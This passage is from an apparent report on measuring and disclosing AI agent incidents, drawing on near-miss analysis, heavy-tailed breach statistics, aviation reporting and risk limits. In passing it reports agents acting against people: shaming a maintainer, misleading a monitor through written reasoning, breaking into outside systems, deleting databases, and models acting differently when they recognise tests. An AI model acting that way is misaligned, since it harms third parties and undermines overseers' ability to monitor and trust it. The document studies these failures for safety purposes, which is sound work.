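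Fixed tests have limitations too. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If newer models are better at recognising tests, a falling rate could reflect that instead of better conduct. Tests also cover only what their designers think of. Kumar and colleagues divide the places where agents fail into 12 types, such as browser agents, memory stores and systems of several agents, and find that InjecAgent's 1,054 cases cover three of them.

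Field records include failures that nobody thought to test for. In the highest-scoring incident that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found, an agent offered a code change to a popular software library. When the maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post to shame him. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which hadn't explicitly asked for anything like this. Field records can also show that a user granted too much access, that a backup didn't exist, and what the victim lost, none of which a simulation can measure. Such cases can suggest new tests, which then show whether the next model still does the same thing.

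### What a comparable series would need

Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a precise question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the risk, which event to count and over what period. For agents, one such question would be: among coding-agent sessions with write access to a live database, how many per quarter end in a deletion that the user didn't ask for? A series that answered it would need at least:

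- a written definition and counting unit that stay the same, with a period of counting both ways whenever either changes
- separate counts for realised harm, near misses and demonstrations, and for control and adversary-directed incidents
- the dates of the event, its detection and its disclosure
- a description of where the compilers searched and how hard, so that readers can see when the effort changed
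- exposure figures for the same agents and the same period
- a dated copy of each edition, with recent months marked as provisional
- an identifier for each incident that other databases can use, as Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* already offers

Control incidents would be easier to start with, because a developer can count the sessions in which one could have occurred. Attempted attacks are harder to count because failed ones mostly go unreported. When Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks, they concluded that the public data weren't enough to tell whether the rate was rising or falling.

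## Estimating rare severe incidents from minor ones and near misses

Even a well-kept series would contain very few of the incidents that people worry about most. Step Finance's loss of $27 million in tokens reaches only the middle level of MIT FutureTech's five-level scale, and nobody has recorded an agent incident at the top level. The rule of three can put an upper bound on the rate of such incidents, but the bound is often loose and applies only to past agents. Forecasts of how often severe incidents will occur therefore have to rely on more common events.

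An analyst can multiply the number of minor incidents by a ratio taken from experience, calculate how close each near miss came to disaster, or fit a curve to the sizes of known losses and extend it to sizes nobody has yet seen. These methods come from factories, nuclear power and insurance, and suit AI agents to different degrees.

### Accident ratios

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that safety managers still quote. He wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird used about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for every serious injury.

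A fixed ratio of minor to major injuries would be convenient. By Heinrich's figures, a company with 58 minor injuries should expect two major ones, and halving the minor injuries would halve the major ones.

Data breaches are a good test because far more of them are on record than agent incidents. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) analyses 1,713 breaches at American organisations between 2005 and 2017, each involving more than 10,000 items of personal data. Its regressions imply that about one in 18 hacks of this size involved more than a million items at the start of 2005, rising to roughly one in four by September 2017. Applying the 2005 ratio in 2017 would therefore have underestimated the number of very large hacks by a factor of about four. The ratio also depends on the victim. At large web companies, half of the breaches in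 the data exceeded 6 million items, while at medical organisations nine in ten were below about 330,000.

Small and large breaches also tend to have different causes. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) reports 627 breaches from lost, discarded or stolen portable devices, the most common type, and 469 from hacking. But in the larger breaches that Wheatley and colleagues studied, lost and stolen hardware accounted for only about 2% of the items exposed, and hacking for about three-quarters. A company could therefore stop losing laptops and still have much the same chance of a very large hack.

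The same confusion has contributed to deaths in industry. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had treated low personal injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe, even though the faults that cause explosions are different from those that cause slips and falls.

A ratio is likely to be even less stable for agents. If a new model succeeds at more of what it attempts, as GPT-6 Astra may have done in AISI's simulated tests, some events that would have been near misses become severe incidents, and the old ratio no longer applies. Giving agents access to more valuable systems has a similar effect. One flaw can cause a hundred minor incidents in a day across copies of the same model, which would enter the ratio as a hundred separate warnings.

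Public records also miss many of the small events that the method needs. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found fewer thefts of under about 70,000 identities than the pattern of larger thefts predicts. They attributed the gap to missing reports, since millions of infected home computers should have produced a huge number of small thefts. Better reporting would raise the ratio of recorded minor incidents to major ones even if the risk stayed the same.

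A ratio is easier to defend when it covers one type of failure by the same model with the same permissions. For example, a developer could measure what share of its coding agent's unrequested deletions hit a live database with no working backup. But this requires examining what, if anything, kept each deletion from becoming a disaster, which precursor analysis does more systematically.

### Precursor analysis

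The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event that could have been a step towards severe damage to a reactor's core. The programme's analysts give each precursor a probability.

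The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. If an event occurred, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event. If a piece of equipment was out of order, they calculate how much this increased the probability of core damage.

Reyes, in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, gives the threshold for a precursor as a probability of one in a million, and for a "significant" precursor as one in 1,000. An earlier NRC annual report counted 138 precursors in a decade and dated the last significant one to 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where corrosion had eaten a hole most of the way through the reactor vessel's lid.

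Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 event reports from plant operators in 2024. Initial screening removed 141 of them, leaving 24 for detailed analysis as potential precursors. The calculated increase in the probability of core damage is typically small. For example, a relief valve at the South Texas Project failed to open from its control-room switch in October 2024, and Hunter (2025), in *Final ASP Analysis*, calculated that the fault had increased that probability by three in a million.

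If p₁ is the probability that the first near miss would have become severe, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on, then:

**expected severe events = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ**

Suppose a company records 20 near misses in a year, and each had, on average, a 0.02 probability of becoming severe (both numbers are invented). The expected number of severe events is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years if conditions stay the same. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one severe event in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A company that counted only severe incidents would probably record none and might conclude that the year was safe.

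The average can hide how much the total depends on a single judgement. If 19 of the near misses had a probability of 0.001 and the twentieth had 0.381, the sum would still be 0.4, but nearly all of it would come from one event. Pooling near misses from many companies makes the total less sensitive to any single event. The nuclear programme does this because its main purpose is to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants, not the risk from each one.

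To estimate the probability that an agent's near miss would have caused severe harm, an analyst lists the safeguards that stood between the event and that harm. Suppose an agent issues a command to delete a customer database and a permission check blocks it. The analyst accounts for the chance that the check could have failed. If the check misses one such command in 10, a separate monitor misses one in 10 and the backup is unusable one time in 5, the probability of a permanent loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, provided the safeguards fail independently.

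Multiplying the three numbers assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the monitor uses the same model as the permission check and misses half of the commands that the check missed. The probability becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01, five times as high. Shared failures like this are a realistic concern. In the PyPI incident, the agent's written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, and a second monitor that read the same reasoning might well have made the same mistake.

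Near misses by copies of one model can share a cause, which changes the risk even when the expected number of severe events stays the same. Suppose all 20 near misses in the example would have become severe under one hidden condition that had a 2% chance of being present. The expected number of severe events is still 0.4 (2% of 20). But the chance of having any is 2%, compared with 33% if the near misses were independent, and all 20 would occur at once. An insurer would need far more capital to survive the shared cause than the independent case, so an estimate should include the degree of dependence as well as the expected number.

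If a company records only half of its near misses, its estimate of how often severe incidents occur will be about half of what it should be. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries monitor near misses as part of incident detection, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They also cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Near misses are probably even harder to find, since there may be no victim to report them. Wheatley and colleagues note that almost-successful attacks seem to be reported less often than data left exposed by accident, and that databases limited to incidents above a minimum financial loss omit such events altogether.

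The NRC also has decades of records on how often valves, pumps and generators fail, but nobody has comparable figures for the safeguards on agents. Some of these safeguards are people. In the UK tests, for example, a software maintainer refused an agent's malicious code, but there is no reliable figure for how often maintainers would accept such code. Even a good estimate for one model may not hold for the next.

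Near misses are easier to study in agents than in reactors, because developers can often replay them. A developer that has saved the model and its environment can run the same situation 500 times in a simulation, remove one safeguard at a time, and count how often severe harm follows. Wheatley and colleagues make a similar point about cyberattacks, which companies can act out in a test at a reasonable cost, unlike earthquakes. The model may behave differently if it recognises a simulation, but replays are still much better than a guess. Precursor analysis is therefore the most promising of the three methods for agents, provided that operators start to record near misses. Even a rough probability would help distinguish a near miss with a one in 10 chance of disaster from one with a one in 10,000 chance.

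### Heavy-tailed severity

The third method fits a probability distribution to the sizes of past losses and uses it to estimate the chance of larger ones, so it needs no data on near misses. The estimate depends mainly on the distribution's tail, which describes the largest losses.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. City populations have a heavy tail, since many cities are more than ten times as large as the average town. A standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. For losses above a minimum size u, it gives the probability that a loss X exceeds x as:

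**Pr(X > x) = (x/u)^(−α)**

The smaller the exponent α, the heavier the tail. If α is 0.7, losses above any given size are 10^0.7, or about 5, times as common as losses above ten times that size. Moving up the scale by a factor of ten therefore makes losses ten times as large but only a fifth as common, so each tenfold range of losses contributes about twice as much to the total as the range below it. If there is no largest possible loss, the total never settles down. Formally:

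**mean = u + ∫ (x/u)^(−α) dx, from x = u to infinity**

For α greater than 1, the mean is αu/(α − 1). For α of 1 or less, the integral grows without limit, so the mean is infinite.

Real losses are finite, but when α is small, the mean depends heavily on the largest possible loss. The table shows the mean for a minimum loss of $10,000, counting any loss above the maximum as equal to the maximum.

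| Largest possible loss | Mean if α = 1.5 | Mean if α = 0.7 | Mean if α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $29,000 | $241,000 | $1.4 million |
| $10 billion | $30,000 | $2.1 million | $122 million |
| No limit | $30,000 | Infinite | Infinite |

For the first column, an analyst can ignore how large the largest possible loss is, but for the other two columns it matters more than almost anything in the record of past incidents.

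#### What studies of data breaches found

Maillart and Sornette analysed 956 thefts and losses of personal data from 2000 to 2008. For events involving more than about 70,000 identities, they estimated α at 0.7 ± 0.1, so the mean would be infinite if breach size had no upper limit. α was similar for companies, universities, government agencies and medical organisations. They also showed that with a tail this heavy, the total number of stolen identities grows more than proportionally with time, even if breaches don't become more frequent. Doubling the length of the record multiplies the total by about 2.7, because a longer record is more likely to include a giant breach. This growth can make the internet look increasingly dangerous even when the underlying risk is constant.

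Edwards and colleagues fitted more than 20 distributions to the sizes of 2,253 American breaches from 2005 to 2015. A log-normal distribution fit best, meaning that the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. This distribution also has a heavy tail, but its mean is always finite. They argued that Maillart and Sornette had looked only at the tail, where the two distributions are indistinguishable. They found no trend in the size or frequency of breaches, and showed that alarming jumps are common even without a trend. In their simulations, a 282% increase in exposed records, similar to one implied by an industry report, occurred in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons.

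In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) studied 619 breaches worldwide, each of more than 50,000 items. The number per year was stable, but the tail exponent α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which means a growing share of the breaches were very large. The researchers also estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million items and would grow by half over the next five years.

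That maximum was far too low. In 2017 Yahoo disclosed that a breach had affected 3 billion accounts, 15 times the estimated maximum. The breach had happened in 2013 but wasn't public when the study appeared. The parameters that Edwards and colleagues published for their log-normal model imply only about a 0.3% chance that a breach of this size would come to light within three years. They had warned that their curve fitted poorly above a million records.

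The 2019 study by Wheatley and colleagues resolves part of the disagreement about trends. Edwards and colleagues had combined hacking with insider theft and payment card fraud. The 2019 study separated out hacking, added two more years of data, and found that hacks had become larger and more frequent, while the sizes of other breaches were roughly stable. For hacks, α fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015.

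The shape of the tail is still uncertain, because a log-normal distribution and a Pareto distribution with a maximum fit the recent hacks equally well. Models that give similar probabilities for ordinary breaches can give very different ones for extreme breaches. Under the Pareto model that Wheatley and colleagues proposed for hacks, a breach of more than 10 million items has about a 1 in 8 chance of exceeding a billion. Under the log-normal model by Edwards and colleagues, the chance is about 1 in 125. Some of this difference arises because the models use data from different years and types of breach.

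The choice of severity measure can matter as much as the choice of curve. If the cost of a breach is proportional to its size raised to the power k, the exponent for costs is α/k. Wheatley and colleagues cite a study that included large breaches and found k to be about 0.3. With α at 0.35, the exponent for costs is about 1.2, so the mean cost is finite even though the mean number of stolen items would be infinite without a maximum. Another analysis, limited to moderate breaches, found k to be 0.76, which gives an exponent of about 0.46 and an infinite mean cost. An insurer should therefore fit the curve to the losses it has to pay, not to the number of files or accounts involved.

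#### Fitting a tail to agent incidents

Agent incidents with a known cost are too rare for this method to work well. The standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of losses above the minimum. With 10 losses and an estimate of 1.0, the 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 1.6, so the mean loss could be finite or infinite. With 100 losses, the interval would still run from about 0.8 to 1.2.

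More data would help only if the incidents came from the same distribution. The exponent for hacks fell by about half in a decade, and agents' capabilities and permissions are changing faster than that. Combining incidents from several generations of agents would make the estimate more precise, but it might not apply to current agents. Sudden loss of control, theft by an attacker and accidental deletion probably also have different tails, as hacks and lost laptops do.

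The method is more useful for deciding which limits to set. Wheatley and colleagues note that the largest existing store of data determines the largest possible breach. For an agent, the equivalent is everything its credentials can reach. In the table, with α at 0.7, reducing the largest possible loss from $10 billion to $10 million cuts the mean loss by almost 90%, without making incidents any rarer. A company can reduce the largest possible loss through spending caps and narrower permissions, without knowing α precisely. But if 1,000 copies of an agent share a flaw and each can lose $10 million, the largest possible loss from a single event is still $10 billion.

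### Whether minor incidents are warnings

The Three Mile Island accident is a strong argument for treating minor incidents as warnings. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they realised their mistake in time to prevent damage to the core. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence at Three Mile Island melted part of the core. The operators there had not been told about the Davis-Besse incident.

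Wheatley and colleagues give another example, the two nuclear power stations at Fukushima in Japan that were hit by the 2011 tsunami. Daini happened to keep an external power line and avoided the complete blackout that Daiichi suffered. They ask whether Daini was better or just lucky. In a record that listed only accidents, Daini would look like a success, and readers would not see how little separated it from Daiichi.

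Others argue that counts of minor incidents are misleading. A low count can create false confidence if it measures a different kind of failure from the severe one, as happened at the Texas City refinery. A high count may only mean that the operator looks harder for problems. With agents, a catastrophe might depend on an ability that current models lack, so no current near miss would resemble it. A model that was good at concealing its actions could also have fewer recorded incidents than a clumsy one.

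A minor incident is evidence about a severe one to the extent that both would involve the same steps and get past the same safeguards. If a coding agent has repeatedly deleted test databases, there is good reason to expect it to delete a live database it has access to. Those deletions provide very little evidence about whether an agent could help someone make a biological weapon. A long run without minor incidents is even weaker evidence about severe ones, unless the operator can show that it would have noticed minor incidents and that its agents had real opportunities to cause them.

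Waiting for an estimate would be a mistake for a few kinds of event. Gomez and colleagues point to the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. They suggest treating an AI event the same way when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm. The theft of a powerful model's weights could meet all three conditions. A single such theft would justify an immediate response, even though one case is too few to fit a curve or calculate a ratio.

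## Incentives to disclose and what a count says about trust

A customer choosing between two AI agents might prefer the one whose developer has fewer incidents on record. The customer would be assuming that developers find most incidents and disclose the ones they find, that the two agents had similar exposure, and that past rates predict future ones.

Suppose developer A's agents cause 10 incidents in a year, of which A finds 9 and discloses 8. Developer B's agents do the same amount of work and cause 40 incidents, of which B finds 10 and discloses 4. B discloses half as many incidents as A, even though its agents cause four times as many.

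A clean record is still worth something, and Bayes' rule shows how much. If a customer initially thinks a developer's agents are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then:

**probability of safe agents, given a clean record = g / (g + b)**

Here g is the chance that safe agents would leave a clean public record, and b is the chance that unsafe agents would. If the developer searches thoroughly for incidents and publishes what it finds, g might be 90% and b 20%, so a clean record raises the probability that the agents are safe from 50% to 82%. If the developer hardly searches, g might be 98% and b 80%, and a clean record raises that probability only to 55%.

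### Hospitals that report more errors

Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, tested a similar inference in hospitals. She expected better-led nursing units to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units randomly selected from two teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators reviewed charts, visited the units every day and collected confidential reports from staff. They counted errors that had harmed or could have harmed a patient, and found between 2.3 and 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days, depending on the unit. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a survey about how their unit worked.

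Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher detected error rates, the opposite of what Edmondson expected. The rank correlation was 0.74, and error rates also correlated with the unit's perceived performance, at 0.76. She attributes this to staff in the better-led units being more willing to report errors. In support of this, the correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that chart review also found. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error data, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. With one exception, his ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that the manager made her feel "on trial".

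Eight units is a very small sample, so a rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.74 runs from 0.05 to 0.95. Staff's stated willingness to report correlated with detected errors at only 0.55, which wasn't significant. Edmondson acknowledges that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones, so the study doesn't show that the open units were safer.

A much larger study, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015), supports the same conclusion with reports from 148 English hospital trusts. In 2011, a trust's reporting rate had almost no correlation with its mortality, adjusted for the mix of patients (−0.01). Reporting was higher where staff said the trust encouraged it (0.26) and lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). Reporting was not significantly correlated with whether staff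 had recently seen an incident (0.09). These correlations are weak, but they suggest that the reporting rate depends at least as much on culture as on the number of incidents. Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to assess hospital safety, a practice English regulators followed at the time.

More reports do not necessarily mean more safety. Howell and colleagues found no link between reporting and mortality. Vogus and Sutcliffe, in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, cite earlier research in which nurses' safety practices benefited patients. A good culture could therefore reduce errors while increasing the share that staff report, so the number of reports could go up or down.

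### Why developers disclose incidents or stay silent

According to Wei and Heim, fear of liability is one of the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting incidents. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. AI developers also risk fines from regulators and the loss of customers, and a listed company may worry about its share price. A better reason for not disclosing a security failure is that a detailed account can help attackers repeat it. Two founders of the company AIUC, writing in SC Media, add that disclosure can reveal sensitive information.

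If a company considered only its own costs, it would disclose an incident when:

**D < q × E**

Suppose disclosing an incident now would cost a company $2 million, and having somebody else reveal it would cost $10 million. The company should disclose if the probability of exposure is above 20%. A legal duty to report raises the cost of exposure by adding a penalty for silence. Exposure is more likely if the victim keeps good security logs. Disclosures by competitors can lower the cost of disclosing, because the company is no longer the only one with bad news, and can make exposure more likely by prompting potential victims to check their systems.

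Several of these incentives were at work between July and October 2026. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI could hardly stay silent once it had identified the agents as its own. Anthropic searched its old evaluations only after OpenAI's admission. Its public count of such incidents then rose from zero to four, although its agents had done nothing new, so its public record would have looked better if it had not searched.

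A competitor's disclosure seems more likely to have prompted Anthropic to act than fear of exposure by a victim, since the first victims Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing. The timing alone can't show whether the motive was conscience, prudence or both. Customers have reason to trust Anthropic's agents less with network access because of the incidents, but they also have reason to trust the company's future disclosures more because it chose to search for incidents and publish what it found.

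A developer that considers only its own interests can also have a reason to delay disclosure. Organisations typically keep security logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar, so victims may be much less likely to discover a breach after three months. OpenAI's notice of the Medicare breach reached Australia about a week before a 90-day log would have expired, and Google took more than 90 days to confirm Gemini's breach of three companies.

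### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Aviation had to overcome the same reluctance. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set up a voluntary reporting programme. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said that reports could not go to the regulator and proposed sending them to NASA instead. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976 and soon received about 400 reports a month. In 2023 the system received 106,087 reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The change of recipient may not fully explain the increase, because an FAA official had also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported.

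The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules:

- **Reporters.** Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else may report an actual or potential safety problem.
- **Confidentiality.** NASA removes identifying details and returns the part of the form that bears the reporter's name. The FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report. NASA does pass on reports of crimes and accidents with the names included.
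- **Limited immunity.** The FAA can still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the reporter meets certain conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous five years. The person must also have filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.
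- **Recipient.** NASA has no power to punish anyone or to order repairs. Its analysts read the reports and alert those who can fix the problem.

The system is good at finding hazards. By the end of 2023, NASA had sent out 7,436 alerts about problems such as confusing taxiway markings and chart errors. But it can't measure how often incidents happen. The FAA warns that the reports cover only a portion of similar events and "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (National Research Council, 2009) also concluded that voluntary reports can't provide statistically valid measures of aviation safety.

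The number of aviation incident reports can change for reasons unrelated to safety. According to Connell's *Aviation Safety Incident Reporting*, the number of incidents in the database reported by cabin crew rose from 61 in 1997 to 388 in 1998, after NASA introduced a form designed for them. Air traffic controllers have historically reported less than pilots, partly because they face different disciplinary rules and gain less from the immunity offered to people who report. Total reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, presumably because the pandemic had grounded so many flights.

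The National Research Council also casts doubt on whether past rates predict future ones. It found that changes in the rates of incidents, and even of non-fatal accidents, had not been shown to predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents. This is a serious problem for using a record of minor agent incidents as a general measure of trustworthiness.

Aviation can estimate how often events occur from sources that don't depend on someone deciding to file a report. Some airlines collect flight recorder data from all their properly equipped aircraft and search it for particular events. According to the National Academies, NASA also surveyed pilots about how many safety events they had experienced and how many flights and hours they had flown, which provided a denominator for calculating rates. AI agents' activity logs are closer to flight recorder data than to voluntary reports, provided somebody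 searches all of them.

### What would transfer to AI developers

The easiest feature to copy would be a recipient that doesn't punish, and the American centre at NIST already comes close. Confidentiality would be harder to copy. A report about a missed altitude could come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most capable agents, so a description of the test might be enough to identify the developer. Confidential reporting would work better for businesses that use agents, because there are many of them. The TechRadar article points out that only these businesses can see what an agent's commands did to their systems, so they also know things that developers don't.

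Companies might also decline to take part. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a similar system, also run by NASA. They doubt that the aviation model suits AI, because competition makes developers reluctant to share technical details, incidents can occur in almost any industry, and unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, are rare at AI companies.

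The conditions for immunity would also need changes. A 10-day deadline would be reasonable, and OpenAI's notice to Australia would have missed it. The phrase "should have known" would be valuable because it would stop a developer from keeping its immunity by not checking its own logs. The five-year condition makes sense for a pilot, but a company that carries out billions of runs could lose its immunity almost at once and then have no further reason to report. A better condition would deny immunity when an incident has the same cause as an earlier one that the developer said it had fixed.

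The main objection is that immunity weakens accountability. A developer that carelessly leaves a hacking test connected to the internet should not escape a penalty just by reporting the incident. Penalties and publicity can also make companies safer. Wei and Heim cite a study in which mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices.

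Much of this objection doesn't apply to the aviation rules, because the immunity they grant is narrow. It excludes accidents and deliberate violations, and the FAA can still act on information it gets from another source. An equivalent for AI could cover near misses and minor control incidents that harmed no outsider, and leave victims free to sue. The Hugging Face intrusion would not qualify. Immunity this narrow would do little to encourage disclosure of the worst incidents, but a legal duty to disclose, with penalties, would work better for those.

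### When the count becomes a target

A count becomes less reliable once someone has a reason to lower it. Suppose a developer promises to halve its incident count. In the first year its agents cause 40 incidents, and it finds 32 by searching all its transcripts. The next year they cause another 40, but it searches only half the transcripts and finds 16. It has kept its promise although its agents are no safer, and incidents in the unsearched transcripts may go on for longer.

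An even easier way to avoid disclosing an incident is to classify it as one that doesn't have to be reported. Wei and Heim describe how American car manufacturers, faced with unclear rules about which safety documents they had to hand over, denied that certain problems were safety-related. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the same problems. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption keys. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

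An agent developer could similarly call an incident a vulnerability, a near miss or a problem of model behaviour, or merge it with an earlier incident. OpenAI's email to Australia called a break-in a "security vulnerability", though there is no evidence that it did so to improve a statistic. The most damaging response is to keep fewer records, because a later auditor can't recover a missing log the way they can correct a bad label. Wei and Heim note that companies may keep fewer records when they fear that the documents will be used against them in court.

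Rewarding high counts would not solve the problem, because staff could file many trivial reports. About 70% of the English hospital reports described incidents without harm. Such reports can be useful for learning, but they are also the easiest to file in bulk. A company that wants a target would do better to choose something it controls directly, such as the share of agent runs it searches for incidents.

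### Measures that are harder to distort

Four other measures say more about how a developer handles incidents, although each has its own weakness.

| Measure | A good result suggests that | How a developer could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay from the first out-of-bounds action to detection | Monitoring works | By not looking for old incidents |
| Share of incidents found internally | The developer finds problems before its victims do | By publishing many trivial incidents |
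| Completeness of disclosure | Outsiders can check the account and learn from it | By giving vague answers to every question |
| Recurrence of the same cause after a repair | Repairs work | By defining each cause very narrowly |

The mean delay to detection can make a conscientious developer look bad. Suppose a developer detects 10 incidents after one day each. If it then searches its old logs and finds five more that each took 200 days to detect, its mean delay rises from one day to (10 × 1 + 5 × 200)/15, or about 67 days. Developers should therefore publish separate figures for live monitoring and for searches of old logs.

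**The share of incidents found internally** instead rewards disclosure. Suppose a victim has exposed one incident and the developer has found 10 others. Publishing one of the 10 gives a share of 1 in 2 (50%), and publishing all 10 gives 10 in 11 (91%). Developers could inflate their share by publishing trivial incidents, but counting only those above a certain severity would limit this. On this measure, Anthropic's four evaluation incidents count in its favour, while the Hugging Face intrusion counts against OpenAI.

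**Completeness** is the easiest of the four for an outsider to check, because the check requires only the published account and a list of questions. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24% of the disclosures in the Agent Incident Ledger fully explained the root cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version. Some omissions may be justified while a weakness remains unfixed, so a fair assessment would repeat the check a few months later.

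Recurrence is the best evidence of whether a developer learns from its incidents, but only repeats that happen after the repair should count. Anthropic's four incidents had much the same cause, but the company discovered them after the fact, so they don't show that a repair failed. A fifth such incident after the repair would be much worse news than the first four. Someone other than the developer should decide whether two incidents have the same cause.

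All four measures still depend on what the developer finds. An auditor could test the developer's detection by planting staged incidents in the logs without telling the monitoring team. If the team found 40 out of 50, its detection rate for incidents of that kind would be about 80%, and customers would have some basis for deciding how much to trust a clean record. The staged incidents would have to vary and include some subtle ones, because a team that finds every obvious break-in may still miss an agent that reads the wrong file.

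## How organisations set and apply a limit on risk

An organisation that can measure its incident rate reliably still has to decide what rate is too high. Safety regulators try to set this limit before an accident, because people may judge the same risk differently just after a loss or when they are about to miss a launch date. AI developers stopped a great deal of work after the incidents of 2026, but they haven't published any numerical risk limit that they used to decide when to stop or resume.

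### Limits that other industries set in advance

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three bands in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). It treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It calls a yearly chance below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if the organisation has made it as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

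Suppose 100 workers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a year. A machine guard that halved this chance would prevent 0.005 deaths a year, a benefit worth £5,000 at the £1 million per death that HSE used in 2001. Even though the risk is already below the upper limit, the employer would probably have to fit a guard costing £10,000 a year, because twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate, but not one costing £500,000.

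A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish 50 separate deaths from one accident that kills 50 people. For a single industrial site, HSE regards an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A frequency-consequence curve sets limits for accidents of every size by plotting how often accidents with at least a given number of deaths are allowed to happen. The curve's slope reflects how much worse society considers large accidents to be. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites allow an accident with 10 or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years, and one with 100 or more at most once in 10 million years, so an accident ten times as large has to be a hundred times as rare.

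Aviation regulators limit the probability of each type of failure in an aircraft's systems. A catastrophic failure, which would normally destroy the aircraft, must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is one in 10 million for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people. Regulators derived the stricter limit from past accident rates. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed there were 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided this rate among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

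The Bank of England requires banks and insurers to set their own impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the most disruption they could tolerate, measured in time and in any other relevant way. A bank might decide, for example, that customers must never go more than 24 hours without being able to make payments. Since March 2025 firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. Firms assume that the disruption has already happened, so they don't have to estimate its probability. This method suits agents well, because a company can test whether it could restore a deleted database within four hours without knowing how often an agent will delete one.

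Software engineers also use error budgets, which Beyer, Jones and colleagues describe in Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). If a service aims to handle 99.9% of requests correctly, its budget is the other 0.1%, or 100,000 failures in a quarter with 100 million requests. Once the budget is used up, the team stops releasing new features until the service is back within its target. A company could treat minor agent incidents the same way and stop granting agents new permissions after, say, the tenth incident in a quarter. An error budget would be a poor limit for severe incidents, since the first might do irreversible harm.

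### A frequency-consequence limit for a firm that runs agents

A firm can draw a frequency-consequence curve in dollars instead of deaths. Suppose it decides that losses of at least $100,000 may happen once a year, and that losses ten times as large must be ten times as rare (all the numbers in this example are invented). Its limit is:

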